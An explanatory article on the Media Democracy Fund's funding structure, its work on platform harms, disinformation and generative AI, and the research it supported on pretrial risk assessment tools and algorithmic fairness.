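# The Media Democracy Fund and its support for work on algorithmic harms and AI accountability

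## What is the Media Democracy Fund, and how does it give money?

The Media Democracy Fund (MDF) is a US grantmaker that raises money from foundations and passes it on to advocacy and civil rights groups working on the internet and digital technology. Helen Brunner, who had advised foundations on free expression and communications policy, founded it in 2006. MDF has no endowment, so its staff raise the budget every year. Its donors have included Democracy Fund, a separate foundation that Pierre Omidyar created.

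MDF began with telecommunications policy and later moved to the conduct of technology companies. Part of that later work concerns automated decision systems, which are software that makes or guides decisions about people, such as whether they get bail or a job, or which adverts they see. Algorithmic discrimination occurs when such a system leads to worse treatment of a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it.

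### From a foundation to a grantee

The Media Democracy Fund calls itself an "intermediary funder" on its website. An intermediary takes money from larger funders, such as foundations, and gives it to smaller groups that it selects. Foundations can then rely on people who know the field instead of vetting dozens of small groups themselves, and the groups can get money from foundations that might otherwise never have heard of them.

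The Media Democracy Fund (MDF) receives its money through the New Venture Fund, a Washington charity that acts as its fiscal sponsor, meaning that it legally houses the project and employs its staff. The Ford Foundation's *Core support for the Media Democracy Fund*, a $1.8 million grant that ran from March 2022 to June 2025, lists the New Venture Fund as the grantee. In the most complete form of fiscal sponsorship, the project has no legal existence of its own and the sponsor owns all the money the project raises, as Nonprofit Brief's *Who Owns the Money in a Fiscally Sponsored Project?* (2026) explains. MDF appears to work this way, since its job advert *Executive Director* has the director reporting to the president of the New Venture Fund and offers the sponsor's benefits package.

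Ford's money legally becomes the New Venture Fund's property, set aside for MDF's purposes. MDF's staff choose a group to support, and the New Venture Fund makes the grant. The New Venture Fund then lists the payment on its tax return together with grants from its more than one hundred other projects. A grantee's accounts may well show income from the New Venture Fund without mentioning MDF.

MDF also spends money on research, briefings for funders, and running coalitions. *New Venture Fund*, the Hewlett Foundation's record of a May 2014 grant for MDF, describes MDF as both a grantmaker and a coordinator of the groups it funds. Part of any gift to MDF therefore pays for its own staff's work, so the total it raises will always exceed what its grantees receive.

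The Media Democracy Action Fund, a 501(c)(4) project affiliated with MDF, makes grants for lobbying. American charities with 501(c)(3) status may lobby only within limits, and private foundations may not earmark grants for lobbying. A 501(c)(4) organisation can lobby much more freely, though donors cannot deduct their gifts to it. MDF says it does not consult its private foundation partners about lobbying, and that none of them takes part in the Action Fund's grantmaking. MDF's website does not name the Action Fund's grantees or legal host.

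The division is not strict, because the New Venture Fund also lobbies within the limits for charities. New Venture Fund's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2026), which covers 2024, reports $43.6 million in lobbying spending, of which $40.5 million was grants to other organisations. The return does not break down lobbying spending by project, so MDF's share is unknown and may be zero.

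### Origins, size and choice of grants

Brunner began with $1.24 million in start-up donations, according to a March 2018 profile by the Center for International Media Assistance (CIMA). For its first six years, MDF worked mostly on who may own media outlets and on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all data equally. Amber French (2024), later its director, joined in January 2014 to raise money and help coordinate the campaign that ended in the US net neutrality rules of 2015. The Hewlett Foundation gave $400,000 in July 2015. The Federal Communications Commission repealed the rules in 2017 and restored them in April 2024, but a federal appeals court struck them down in January 2025.

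MDF's other long-running job has been to manage the NetGain Partnership, a group of large US foundations, formed in February 2015, that coordinate their technology funding. Members pledge resources and work together on platform research, on regulation and governance, and on educating other funders. MDF took over managing the partnership in 2018. Ford has paid for that work partly through its general grants to MDF, including the $1.8 million one, and partly through smaller grants for NetGain alone. It approved $250,000 in June 2019, and its grant *Core support for the Media Democracy Fund to manage the NetGain partnership* added $300,000 for February 2023 to April 2024. It is not clear whether MDF still has the job, because the director's advert gives the years as 2018 to 2024 while MDF's website describes the role in the present tense.

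MDF's most quoted figure is "more than $50 million" since 2006, but it may be out of date. The director's advert uses it twice, once for "investments" and once for grants to over 200 organisations. The same passage places MDF in its sixteenth year, which would date it to about 2022. If so, the figure was already some years old when the advert was circulating in 2025, and the true total is higher by an unknown amount. CIMA had earlier reported more than $25 million in grants by March 2018.

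MDF secured more than $9 million in 2023, as French wrote in her farewell letter. In 2024 it moved more than $4.5 million in grants and contracts, according to the advert. These two single-year figures measure money coming in and money going out, so the gap between them is not evidence of a collapse. The 2024 figure may also be incomplete, since the advert's wording ("has moved") and its reference to MDF's founding "18 years ago" suggest it was drafted before the year ended.

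Individual grants are small. In 2018, CIMA put the typical grant at around $30,000, with occasional project grants above $100,000. MDF has not published a later average. CIMA also found that 85 percent of the 2016 grant money had stayed in North America.

In 2018 MDF did not accept unsolicited proposals or telephone enquiries. A grant usually began when staff invited a request, although an organisation could use a form on the website to gauge MDF's interest. MDF made most awards in a single round each summer. During the rest of the year, a Rapid Response Fund supported timely projects that needed money at once to respond to sudden opportunities or threats. It did not cover organisational emergencies or anything that the summer round would normally support. MDF also ran funds for particular issues, including surveillance and copyright.

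The fund's website still describes a yearly cycle with room for quick grants in between. This is a sensible way to spend modest sums fast, and the fund gave preference to constituencies that policy debates had left out. This approach also makes the choice of grantees depend on what a few staff members know, and outsiders cannot see which groups they considered but did not fund.

### Since 2024

French left on 17 May 2024 after ten years at MDF, six of them as executive director or co-director. She wrote that the organisation had "never been stronger". Jacquelyn Mason, previously MDF's director of programmes according to the Skoll Foundation, became interim executive director. MDF's website also lists an interim chief of staff and an interim grants manager. Media Democracy Fund's *Executive Director* (2025), a job posting dated 8 August 2025, shows that the search for a permanent director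 was still open about fifteen months after French left. No announcement of an appointment has come to light since, and Mason is the last leader MDF has named.

The advert gives the reason for the search: big funders that used to rely on MDF to spot new areas "now have in-house expertise", and MDF wants to "reimagine its role as an intermediary funder". That is a serious admission, since expertise is much of what an intermediary offers.

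The Ford Foundation's grants fit this description. In April 2024, the month in which French announced her departure, Ford approved *Tie-off core support for the Media Democracy Fund*, a $350,000 grant running from March 2024 to March 2026. Foundations use "tie-off" for a last grant that lets a recipient adjust before support ends. The grant averages $175,000 a year, whereas Ford's *Core support for the Media Democracy Fund to increase philanthropic investment* provided $1.715 million for the single year from August 2019. Ford was ending its support for MDF but not for the New Venture Fund as a whole. Its *Core support for Future Currents* gave another of the New Venture Fund's projects $400,000 in October 2025.

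It is unclear whether MDF still makes grants. Its website says it does, but the page is undated. The latest dated figure for its grantmaking is for 2024, and no grants from 2025 or 2026 were found.

For years MDF's sponsor, the New Venture Fund, paid Arabella Advisors to handle its administration. Republican politicians attacked Arabella, a for-profit consultancy, for its links to liberal donors. The Gates Foundation cut its ties with Arabella in June 2025, and in November Arabella announced that it was closing, as The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Arabella Advisors Dissolves After Years of GOP-Led Investigations* (2025) reported. The New Venture Fund led the purchase of the part of the business that served fiscal sponsors, which became a new company, Sunflower Services (2025). Sunflower now handles finance, staffing and grants management for the New Venture Fund and others. The legal sponsor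 is the same, so on paper little changes for MDF beyond who handles the sponsor's administration. No comparable change at the New Venture Fund in 2026 is known.

Grants from MDF's sponsor, the New Venture Fund, also fell, from $593 million in 2023 to $460 million in 2024, according to the fund's tax return. Even if MDF had given out all of its $4.5 million as grants, that would be about one percent of the 2024 total.

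In October 2025 a group of foundations launched Humanity AI, a $500 million initiative on AI and the public good. That amount is ten times what MDF reports for its whole history. The Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists Ford, MacArthur and Mozilla among the founding partners. All three have also given to MDF.

The first round shared out $8 million, more than MDF moved in 2024, and most recipients got $500,000 each. Several of them work directly on AI accountability:

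- the AI Now Institute, for policy research on AI's effects on labour, climate and government
- the Center for Democracy and Technology, for advocacy on civil rights and civil liberties
- the Center on Resilience & Digital Justice, for work on accountability and repair after AI harms
- the Distributed AI Research Institute, for research that communities lead
- TechEquity, for holding the technology industry to account

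Humanity AI also promised a $10 million open call, whereas MDF's grant rounds were by invitation only. A single $500,000 award is more than sixteen times MDF's average grant in 2018. MDF could still be useful to groups too small for an award of that size, but it is no longer an obvious first choice for a foundation that wants to spend money on AI.

### What outsiders can see

Conservative critics object to the whole structure. InfluenceWatch, an online directory from the Capital Research Center, a conservative think tank, calls the New Venture Fund a "dark money" conduit that lets donors hide their identity. The *NVF IRS Complaint* (2025) alleges that the New Venture Fund had paid Arabella more than $230 million in fees since 2006 while Arabella's founder held a large stake in the firm. Washington's attorney general had already looked into allegations that Arabella was breaking nonprofit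 tax law and concluded in 2024 that they were unfounded. OpenSecrets, a nonpartisan tracker of political money, has also raised concerns about secrecy, writing of grants to "opaque groups with minimal disclosure" in a passage quoted in WordDisk's *New Venture Fund*, a copy of an encyclopedia article.

The critics are correct on the narrow point. The donor schedule in the public copy of the New Venture Fund's 2024 return has only the word "restricted" where names and amounts would go, which the law allows. But MDF's main institutional donors are public. Ford and Hewlett publish their grants for MDF individually, and Democracy Fund has a public entry for its own. CIMA's 2018 profile names eleven funding partners, including Microsoft and Tumblr, which matters because MDF campaigns on the conduct of technology companies. InfluenceWatch itself prints a long list of donors taken from MDF's website.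 The individual donors, the size of most gifts, and the full list of the more than 40 funders that French counted during her tenure are still not public.

MDF's grants are harder to trace than its funding. *Staying True to Work that Strengthens Democracy* (2025), published by its sponsor, New Venture Fund, presents the sponsor's tax returns as part of proper oversight. The returns name American recipients, but a typical entry lists $90,000 to 1Hood Media Academy in Pittsburgh for "civil rights, social action, advocacy" without naming the project that chose the grantee. Even when a recipient is a known ally of MDF, another New Venture Fund project could have made the grant, so the returns alone cannot show that a payment came from MDF.

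Grants abroad are even harder to trace. The return lists 312 foreign recipients only by region, broad purpose and amount, such as $158,545 for "technology and innovation" in Europe. This affects Tech Exchange, the MDF programme that helps advocacy groups pay for a technologist, because most of its host organisations are outside the United States.

The remaining evidence is what MDF and its partners choose to publish. MDF has named some host organisations and grantees, and in 2020 it had a list of grantees online, from which InfluenceWatch took the Brennan Center for Justice, Free Press and others. No current itemised list of its AI grants has been found. The useful test of whether MDF supported a particular group is therefore whether MDF, the recipient or another funder has stated this in writing, with the kind of support and the years. A name from the 2020 list doesn't meet this test, because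 InfluenceWatch repeats it without an amount, a purpose or a year.

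## How did the fund come to AI, and what harms does it see?

MDF came to AI through its work on social media companies. In 2017 its staff began developing strategies against what they called "digital threats to democracy", and French counts a "widely-adopted framework for platform harms" among the results. Platforms here are companies such as Facebook, Amazon and Uber that connect users with advertisers, sellers or workers. The work covered algorithms as the software these companies used to rank posts, place adverts and take content down. NetGain held a public event on AI's social effects at the Museum of Contemporary Art Chicago in May 2018, but it focused on what artists could contribute.

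MDF has not said which document contains the framework. The most likely candidate is *Modern Platform Companies and the Public Interest*, a survey of harms and responses that the consultancy Freedman released in August 2018. ORS Impact, an evaluation firm, summarised it in Democracy Fund's *Platform Accountability Document Review* (2020). Freedman's interviewees complained that companies disclosed too little for campaigners to define the core problems. They thought that many groups already worked on disinformation but few shared long-term goals. They also expected fights over privacy, hate speech and algorithmic discrimination to set public interest groups against companies that had funded them. That forecast was awkward for MDF because Microsoft was among its donors that year.

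A second study, NetGain Partnership's *Platform Accountability* (2020), examined the question abroad. Eight researchers led by Andrew Puddephatt of Cedar Partners carried out 85 interviews covering Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, South Africa and the European Union. They sorted the harms into four groups: content, users' concerns, work, and the wider economy. The harms discussed in the partnership's webinars that year included hate and disinformation during the pandemic, Amazon's dismissal of workers who had protested for protective equipment, and the fees that delivery apps charged struggling restaurants.

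### The Disinfo Defense League and its demands

MDF launched the Disinfo Defense League (DDL) in June 2020, during a pandemic, a presidential election and the protests over the murder of George Floyd. The league is a network of community groups that share training, research and strategy against "racialized disinformation". Free Press' *Disinfo Defense League Releases Policy Demands for Addressing Racialized Disinformation* (2021) defines the term as the deliberate use of false or misleading information to incite hate, divide social justice groups or discredit their movements.

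In 2021, the Rockefeller Foundation gave MDF a grant for the league. Democracy Fund Voice's *Disinfo Defense League* records $500,000 for 2021 to May 2023 and another $350,000 over three years from 2023. Democracy Fund Voice, the advocacy affiliate of Democracy Fund, paid this money to the Media Democracy Action Fund. Its grant page lists the Sixteen Thirty Fund, a 501(c)(4) organisation, as the Action Fund's legal host, a fact missing from MDF's own website. The league could therefore draw on money suited to lobbying as well as on charitable grants.

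In December 2021, 35 organisations published a policy platform in the name of the Disinfo Defense League, which gave the league an agenda to lobby for. MDF did not sign the platform, and an organisation's signature is not evidence that MDF funded it. Still, the platform is the most detailed legal programme to come out of anything MDF has convened. The Disinfo Defense League (2022) attached the text to a letter to a House subcommittee.

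The signatories want companies to collect only the data a service needs. A phone number given for security, for instance, should not go to other firms. They say people should be able to see, correct, delete and download their records, whatever language they use, and police should need a warrant before buying information from data brokers, which trade in personal details.

The signatories' central demand on algorithms is that Congress outlaw profiling and targeting that amount to discrimination by age, race or sex in employment, housing, lending and online commerce. They also want Congress to investigate voting rights violations that result from abusive data practices. They accept that some personalised adverts and recommendations are harmless or useful if users can see and control what is going on.

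Transparency is meant to make the ban enforceable. Companies would have to explain how they profile people and decide which content, goods or services to offer them, in plain language for users and in full for regulators and researchers. They would also have to run regular bias audits, allow independent analysis, and immediately disclose any discrimination they found in their algorithms. Whistleblowers and outside researchers would get legal protection. Federal law would set a minimum, and states could go further.

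Much of this follows a model bill that Free Press Action and the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law drafted in 2019. In the June 2022 letter, thirteen league members supported similar ideas in the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, which they called "a strong start". That bill never reached a full House vote.

### The AI briefings of 2023

The league's demands came almost a year before the release of ChatGPT. MDF turned to generative AI (systems that produce text, images or sound on request) through NetGain. In July and August 2023, NetGain Partnership (2023) held four webinars with the consultancy Computer Says Maybe, and Alix Dunn facilitated them.

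NetGain Partnership's *AI Summer session 1*, held on 24 July, introduced large language models, the systems behind chatbots. William Isaac of DeepMind and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, discussed what the technology is and isn't, and how it might affect public information. Two days later, at NetGain Partnership's *AI Summer session 2* (2023), Alondra Nelson spoke about AI and civil rights, including voting. She had led the work on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of non-binding White House principles.

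On 2 August, Connor Dunlop of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, spoke about the EU's AI Act at NetGain Partnership's *AI Summer session 3*. The organisers wanted to know, in part, whether the law would help accountability campaigns outside Europe. The next day, in *AI Summer session 4*, Nabiha Syed of the news outlet The Markup presented what the organisers called "speculative" scenarios for coming elections.

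Apart from the introduction, the programme applied the concerns of 2017 to a new technology. The range of concerns widened in 2024, when the two hosts began monthly sessions for foundations. NetGain Partnership's *Generative AI Learning Labs* promised "values-focused" education on a topic that the hosts said "brings more heat than light in funder spaces". One session covered data centres' use of water and electricity, and another, NetGain Partnership's *Generative AI November Learning Lab*, covered surveillance, policing and warfare.

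That November session is the latest known AI work by MDF, the league or NetGain. No statement on AI from any of them dated 2025 or 2026 has been found, and in August 2026 the newest item on NetGain's home page was from March 2024. The account below therefore describes MDF's view as of early 2024, before most of the systems now in use existed.

### How data becomes a civil rights harm

French gave the fullest version of that view in *Interview with Amber French (Media Democracy Fund)* (Hopkinson, 2024). She said that a "handful of tech giants and state actors" control much of the internet, that many popular services make their money by extracting personal data, and that people who want to deceive or divide use the same tools as advertisers. She said generative AI was "only accelerating" these dynamics but did not explain how. Presumably she meant that it makes convincing material cheaper to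 produce and gives companies another reason to gather data.

A job advert shows how data collection can lead to discrimination. A warehouse company might pay a social network to advertise vacancies. The network has logged where its users live, what they read and whom they know, and its software uses those records to guess who is worth reaching. An address and a set of reading habits can act as a proxy for race, even if the records never mention it. For this reason, Upturn, a research group whose work appears in Democracy Fund's review, rejected simply deleting demographic fields. If the software then shows the vacancy mostly to white users, Black users lose the chance to apply, and it is hard for them to complain because they never saw the advert. A notice about a polling place could fail to reach people in the same way.

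The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law calls this "digital redlining", after the twentieth-century practice of using neighbourhood data to deny people opportunities. The comparison explains why MDF treats data collection as a matter of civil rights as well as privacy. It also explains the league's demands. Limits on collection would leave less data in the profile, audits would reveal the skew, and the ban would give the excluded applicant a legal claim.

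The courts may not accept this. Participants at a meeting on platform accountability, whose notes ORS Impact reviewed for Democracy Fund, warned that judges might treat discriminatory algorithms as protected speech under the First Amendment. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which shields platforms from liability for much of what users post, is another obstacle. The Stigler Committee on Digital Platforms interpreted it as also covering the promotion of content, which would mean companies aren't responsible for algorithmic bias.

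MDF seeks change through both law and organising. French wanted "appropriate mechanisms" to hold companies accountable, and she thought that no single organisation or foundation could bring about the change. On its website, MDF describes itself as "a catalyst for racial justice and equity in digital society" and speaks of "power building" with the people and movements affected. French also said that people should be able to enjoy the benefits of technology and know that they have protection.

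### How well documented are the harms?

French told Hopkinson that technology's harms are "well-documented and well-understood", in response to the common belief that its benefits are plain and its harms vague. Her claim that the harms are well documented holds up well for discrimination in adverts and hiring. Researchers have found that adverts can reach a skewed audience even when the advertiser's targeting did not cause the skew.

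The claim that these harms are "well-understood" is harder to accept. Freedman's interviewees named secrecy as a major barrier, and the league wants researchers to have access to company data because it would show how often discrimination happens and how many people it affects. Good studies can prove that a harm exists without showing how widespread it is. French also cited greater public understanding of these harms as a sign of MDF's success, but news coverage, court cases and personal experience would have raised awareness anyway.

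The evidence is weakest on whether AI-generated disinformation sways voters. In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, a paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, Simon and Altay (2025) argue that commentators overestimated the effect of generative AI on the elections of 2023 and 2024. Their main reason is that mass persuasion rarely works, whatever the tool. They cite a meta-analysis of 40 field experiments that estimated the average effect of campaign contact and advertising on candidate choice in US general elections at zero. Nine further experiments by the same researchers also averaged zero. Another team removed political adverts from participants' Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 presidential election and detected no change in turnout, polarisation or views of the candidates.

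If billions of dollars of professional advertising barely influence voters, large numbers of cheap fakes probably won't either. In the one exception the paper reports, an eight-month online campaign aimed at two million persuadable voters produced slight differences in turnout.

Others see a more immediate danger. American Community Media's *AI Threatens to Destabilize Elections* (2024) advertised a briefing on fake images aimed at ethnic voters, with speakers from California Common Cause and Chinese for Affirmative Action. Such images can exist and offend people without changing an election result, so the two positions are less opposed than they seem. An average over a whole electorate could also hide an effect on a small community that gets its news in another language. A false polling date can do harm just by reaching someone who believes it, and we can learn little about that from experiments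 on persuasion.

Simon and Altay also worry that the focus on AI draws attention away from voter disenfranchisement and the intimidation of election officials. MDF's allies would probably agree, since voter suppression was one of the reasons for the league. But the paper weakens any case for funding that rests on AI fakes swinging national elections. NetGain was more careful than French on this point, acknowledging in its notice for a June 2024 session on elections that there was "little sense" of how generative AI would affect them. The question is still open, because the paper's evidence comes mostly from conventional campaigning and falls well short of covering the systems available in 2026.

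### The free-speech objection

Work against disinformation requires someone to decide what is false, and critics fear what governments and companies will do with that power. According to Democracy Fund's review, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, accepts that companies may moderate some content. But it objects that governments have pressed companies to police speech and that companies have removed valuable speech, often with no notice or appeal. In January 2025, Public Knowledge's *Policy Primer for Free Expression and Content Moderation* (2025) described "a significant political backlash to the study of disinformation" and the first Supreme Court cases on the government's role in moderation.

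These doubts also exist among MDF's natural allies. An extract from the Cedar Partners study on the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's website describes civil society groups as broadly in favour of regulating platforms but divided over regulating content. In PEN America's *Coalition Urges White House to Establish Disinformation Defense and Free Expression*, the groups calling for a federal task force on disinformation conceded that such efforts risk "enabling censorship". They proposed addressing this by having the task force consult free-expression and racial-equity organisations.

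The league's better reply is that most of its demands do not concern speech. Limits on data collection, bias audits and a ban on discriminatory job adverts would leave people free to post what they like. The Lawyers' Committee adds that hateful harassment also silences people, since users who censor themselves or leave a service have lost their equal right to use it.

This defence does not cover one of the signatories' demands. They wanted the Federal Communications Commission to warn broadcasters against inaccurate claims about the pandemic, and to check whether broadcasters were serving the public interest before renewing their licences. The rule they relied on applies only when a broadcaster knowingly airs false information about a catastrophe and substantial harm is foreseeable. But a regulator that can hold up a licence over false statements can do so to any broadcaster the government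 in power dislikes.

### What the account leaves out

French's interview, the league's platform and the published descriptions of the 2023 briefings don't mention loss of control, the possibility that advanced AI systems will pursue aims nobody intended and that people will be unable to correct or stop them. The omission reflects a wider split in philanthropy. In a later survey of AI funding, Freedman Consulting describes a separate group of "existential-risk funders" who worry about global catastrophe and pay for research, specialist training and AI safety companies. It lists NetGain elsewhere, as a collaborative for technology accountability.

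People who prioritise catastrophic risks argue that some harms would be too large to reverse, so waiting for documented harm would mean acting too late. This is a problem for French's position, because a standard of documented harm will always favour injuries that have already happened many times. The case for MDF's priorities is that people are losing jobs, homes and votes now, that civil rights law offers a way to help them, and that the communities with most at stake have had little say in how these systems are built or regulated. MDF's grants were also typically around $30,000, and it could expect to achieve more with that amount by funding a local coalition than by funding technical research on frontier models.

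That is a good reason for MDF to specialise, but it doesn't make loss of control less likely. The two camps could still back some of the same laws. An engineer who finds that a company has hidden a dangerous failure in a model needs much the same protection as one who finds that the company's adverts exclude Black applicants. The league asked Congress for that protection in 2021.

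## What have the groups it supported found about automated decisions?

Groups with a documented link to MDF have produced two substantial pieces of research on automated decisions. One is a national survey of the risk scores that US courts use when deciding whom to release before trial. The other tested how Facebook's software determines who sees an advert. MDF very probably helped fund the researcher who began the survey, but nobody has established that MDF funded the Facebook study.

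### Technologists inside advocacy groups

MDF supported this research mainly through Tech Exchange, its technologist programme with the Ford Foundation. According to MDF's *Public Interest Technology Fellowships*, Ford and MDF give a matching grant, and the host organisation creates a full-time post of at least 12 months with a salary, benefits and training. MDF has not published the size of the match.

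The host and the technologist choose the project together. MDF runs the network around the project, with monthly conference calls, a private Slack channel and at least one meeting a year at an internet freedom conference. MDF invited about 20 organisations each June to apply for ten places.

MDF says Tech Exchange began in 2015 on its fellowships page and in 2017 on its home page. The earlier date is right, because the list of hosts begins with eight organisations in 2015-16. The later one may reflect a change of label. An older description kept by the Civic Tech Field Guide presents the placements as work on "Internet Freedom issues", and MDF's home page now calls the field public interest technology. The home page also places most hosts outside the United States. That is true of the last listed cohort, in 2021-22, but most hosts in every earlier cohort were American.

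The hosts most relevant to algorithms were these:

- Media Mobilizing Project, a community organising group in Philadelphia, from 2016 to 2018
- Color of Change, a racial justice group, from 2017 to 2021
- the New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU), from 2017 to 2019
- the Center on Privacy and Technology at Georgetown Law, in 2018-19

The Center for Media Justice, now called MediaJustice, and Open MIC, which works with shareholders, hosted technologists in 2017-18. MDF names the hosts but doesn't say what each technologist produced, so the results of its support for Color of Change, NYCLU and Georgetown are not documented.

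A smaller programme, PhDX, sent doctoral students in computing to Washington policy groups for two consecutive summers. Open Society Foundations paid for the pilot in 2017, when two students from the University of Florida went to Upturn and Free Press. Later hosts included the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) in 2018 and 2020, and the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights in 2019 and 2020. MDF lists ten placements over the four years.

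### How a record becomes a risk score

MDF gives an analysis of pretrial risk assessment tools as an example of a Tech Exchange project. After an arrest, a judge decides whether to release the defendant until the case ends. Under money bail, release often depends on what the defendant can pay. Californians who use a bail bond typically pay 10 percent of the bail amount, and they usually lose that money even if prosecutors never file charges, according to the Judicial Council of California's *Report to the Legislature* (2026). Risk assessment tools are meant to base the decision instead on an estimate of whether the person will miss court or be arrested again.

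The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is one of the most widely used of these tools. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropy, developed it from about 750,000 past cases. The PSA uses nine factors, all about the person's age, current charge and record. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) lists the points for each factor.

Take an invented defendant who is 22 and has been arrested for a non-violent offence while another charge is pending. He has one earlier misdemeanour conviction, also non-violent, and missed one court date last year. He has never served a sentence. The tool calculates three results:

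- **Missing court.** He gets one point for the pending charge, one for the conviction and two for the missed date. Four points convert to a score of 4 on a scale of 1 to 6.
- **New arrest.** He gets two points for being under 23, three for the pending charge, one for the misdemeanour and one for the missed date. Seven points convert to a score of 5 out of 6.
- **New violent arrest.** He gets one point for the pending charge and one for the conviction. The violence flag appears at four points, so he avoids it. If his current charge were violent, he would get two more points and the flag.

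If he were 23 with the same record, his new-arrest score would fall from 5 to 4. If he were still 22 but had no pending charge, it would fall to 3. The pending charge counts for more than any other single item in that score, though nobody has yet proved it in court.

Each court system then writes its own table that matches scores to conditions of release, such as supervision. The judge can depart from it.

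The PSA's formula is published and anyone can do the sum above, so MDF's objection that the inputs to these tools were "largely hidden from the public" doesn't apply to it. The dispute continues because critics also object to the records that go into the formula. Race is not one of the nine factors, but police decide whom to arrest, and heavier policing of a neighbourhood gives its residents longer records. "We don't have crime data. We have arrest data," the data scientist Cathy O'Neil said at the launch of the Philadelphia group's database.

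### Why a score can be fair and unfair at once

A second problem would remain even if the records were perfect, as an invented example shows. Suppose a tool sorts people into high and low risk, and police later rearrest 60% of those who score high and 10% of those who score low. These rates are the same for two groups of 1,000 people each, but the overall rearrest rate is 20% in Group A and 40% in Group B.

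Those figures determine how many people in each group must score high. If that number is *h*, then 0.6*h* + 0.1(1,000 − *h*) must equal 200 in Group A and 400 in Group B, so *h* is 200 in Group A and 600 in Group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High score, rearrested | 120 | 360 |
| High score, never rearrested | 80 | 240 |
| Low score, rearrested | 80 | 40 |
| Low score, never rearrested | 720 | 360 |
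| Share of never-rearrested people who scored high | 80 of 800 (10%) | 240 of 600 (40%) |

A high score means a 60% chance of rearrest in both groups, so a judge can read it the same way in each. But people in Group B who would not be rearrested are four times as likely to get a high score as similar people in Group A. The tool makes the opposite error more often in Group A, where it gives a low score to 40% of the people who are later rearrested, compared with 10% in Group B.

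Better programming cannot remove the conflict while the scores are imperfect and the groups' rearrest rates differ. The designer could raise the threshold for a high score in Group B, but the same label would then mean a different likelihood of rearrest in each group. Defenders of risk tools tend to stress that a score means the same for everyone, while critics stress who is harmed by the mistakes, and both can be right about the same tool.

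In 2019, the Center for Court Innovation tested its own risk assessment tool on New York City data. The tool rated 37% of Black people, 29% of Latino people and 18% of white people as moderate-high or high risk. It also wrongly put Black and Latino people in the higher categories more often than white people.

### Mapping Pretrial Injustice

MDF does not say which host analysed the pretrial tools, but it was very probably Media Mobilizing Project. LittleSis' *Di Luong has/had a position (Researcher) at Media Mobilizing Project* copies a staff biography that calls Luong a "Technology Fellow" researching risk assessment tools. The group later renamed itself Movement Alliance Project and, with MediaJustice, published the database *Mapping Pretrial Injustice*. In its acknowledgements, the two groups thank Luong for "kicking off and coordinating the research". The earliest interview they cite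 took place on 4 April 2017, a few months after Tech Exchange posts in that cohort would normally have begun.

None of these sources states that Tech Exchange paid for Luong's post, so the connection is a strong inference. The interviews continued until July 2019, after the group's time as a host had ended, and by then the work had other backers. Generocity's *Hannah Sassaman of Media Mobilizing Project is a 2017 Soros Justice Fellow* (2017) reported that Open Society Foundations had given the group's policy director a fellowship that year. Sassaman used it to work on pretrial algorithms. The MacArthur Foundation gave the group $770,000 in 2019. MDF probably helped start the research.

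The researchers wanted to know where courts used the tools and what happened to jails afterwards. They emailed more than 530 state and county officials and held 38 interviews, mostly by telephone, using a set of 27 questions. They also drew on government websites, academic studies and documents that other people had obtained under freedom of information law. Their spreadsheet covers over 300 jurisdictions and lists each tool's developer, factors, scoring and any tests of its accuracy. Some of those jurisdictions are whole states, so the spreadsheet represents more than 1,000 counties.

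*Pretrial Populations*, by Movement Alliance Project and MediaJustice, mainly found that courts knew little about the effects of their tools. The researchers asked 52 jurisdictions about jail numbers, and only nine reported a fall while using a tool. Two-thirds did not track the change or could not say what effect the tool had. No interviewee could link a tool to a reduction in racial disparities, and many could not give the racial make-up of their jails.

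Campaigners can easily overstate the first of those numbers. If two-thirds of the 52 had no answer, only about 17 did, and nine of those reported a fall. The survey is therefore better evidence that results went unmeasured than that the tools failed. The researchers say openly that they want to help campaigns against pretrial detention. They also acknowledge weaknesses in their data, warning in *Purpose and Caveats* that they may have "talked to the wrong person" and that counties may have changed tools since.

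Studies in the database provide better evidence of the tools' effects. Kentucky made risk assessment compulsory in 2011. The Appeal's *New Data Suggests Risk Assessment Tools Have Little Impact on Pretrial Incarceration* reported findings by Megan Stevenson, a law professor at George Mason University. She found that the tools recommended immediate release without bail in 90 percent of cases there, but judges followed the recommendation in only 29 percent. Release rates rose at first, then returned to their old level within about three years. Black and white defendants had been about equally likely to get release without bail before the law, but afterwards the rate for white defendants was 10 percent higher.

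The effect of a risk assessment depends on when it happens as well as on judges. In Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, releases rose after the court adopted the Public Safety Assessment, but most of the change came at a stage before anyone had calculated a score. In Virginia, some people spent days in jail before an assessment rated them low risk. A systematic review that the database also cites found no strong evidence that such tools cut incarceration significantly.

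### The case for the tools, and where they stand now

Supporters argue that judges who decide without a tool are also biased and inconsistent, and that a published formula at least gives everyone the same points for the same record. The Judicial Council of California cites research finding that validated tools can predict risk better than unaided human judgement. New Jersey's jail population fell after the state adopted the PSA and overhauled money bail in 2017, but its racial make-up barely changed. Because the state made both changes at once, it is hard to know how much of the fall was due to the PSA.

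The most recent large test supports the PSA's predictions. *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment* (Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg, 2025) examined 10,872 felony cases in two New Mexico court districts. In the lowest risk category for missing court, 90% of defendants appeared, compared with 48.5% in the highest. On the scale for new arrests or charges, the share of defendants who avoided one fell from 92% in the lowest category to about 60% in the highest. Predictions of violence were weaker. The researchers recommended that New Mexico keep using the tool but give judges more information about its uncertainty.

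They could not test for racial bias because race and ethnicity were missing for 64.6% of their sample. An earlier study of Bernalillo County, which includes Albuquerque, had the data and found no significant difference by race in how well the tool predicted. In that study, the tool ranked a randomly chosen defendant who missed court as riskier than one who did not about 64% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. For violence, the figure was 57%.

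The New Mexico results are compatible with the Philadelphia group's, because a score can sort people correctly without reducing the jail population if judges ignore it or set harsh conditions for everyone above the lowest category. Supporters have good evidence that the PSA predicts something, but much less that it gets people out of jail.

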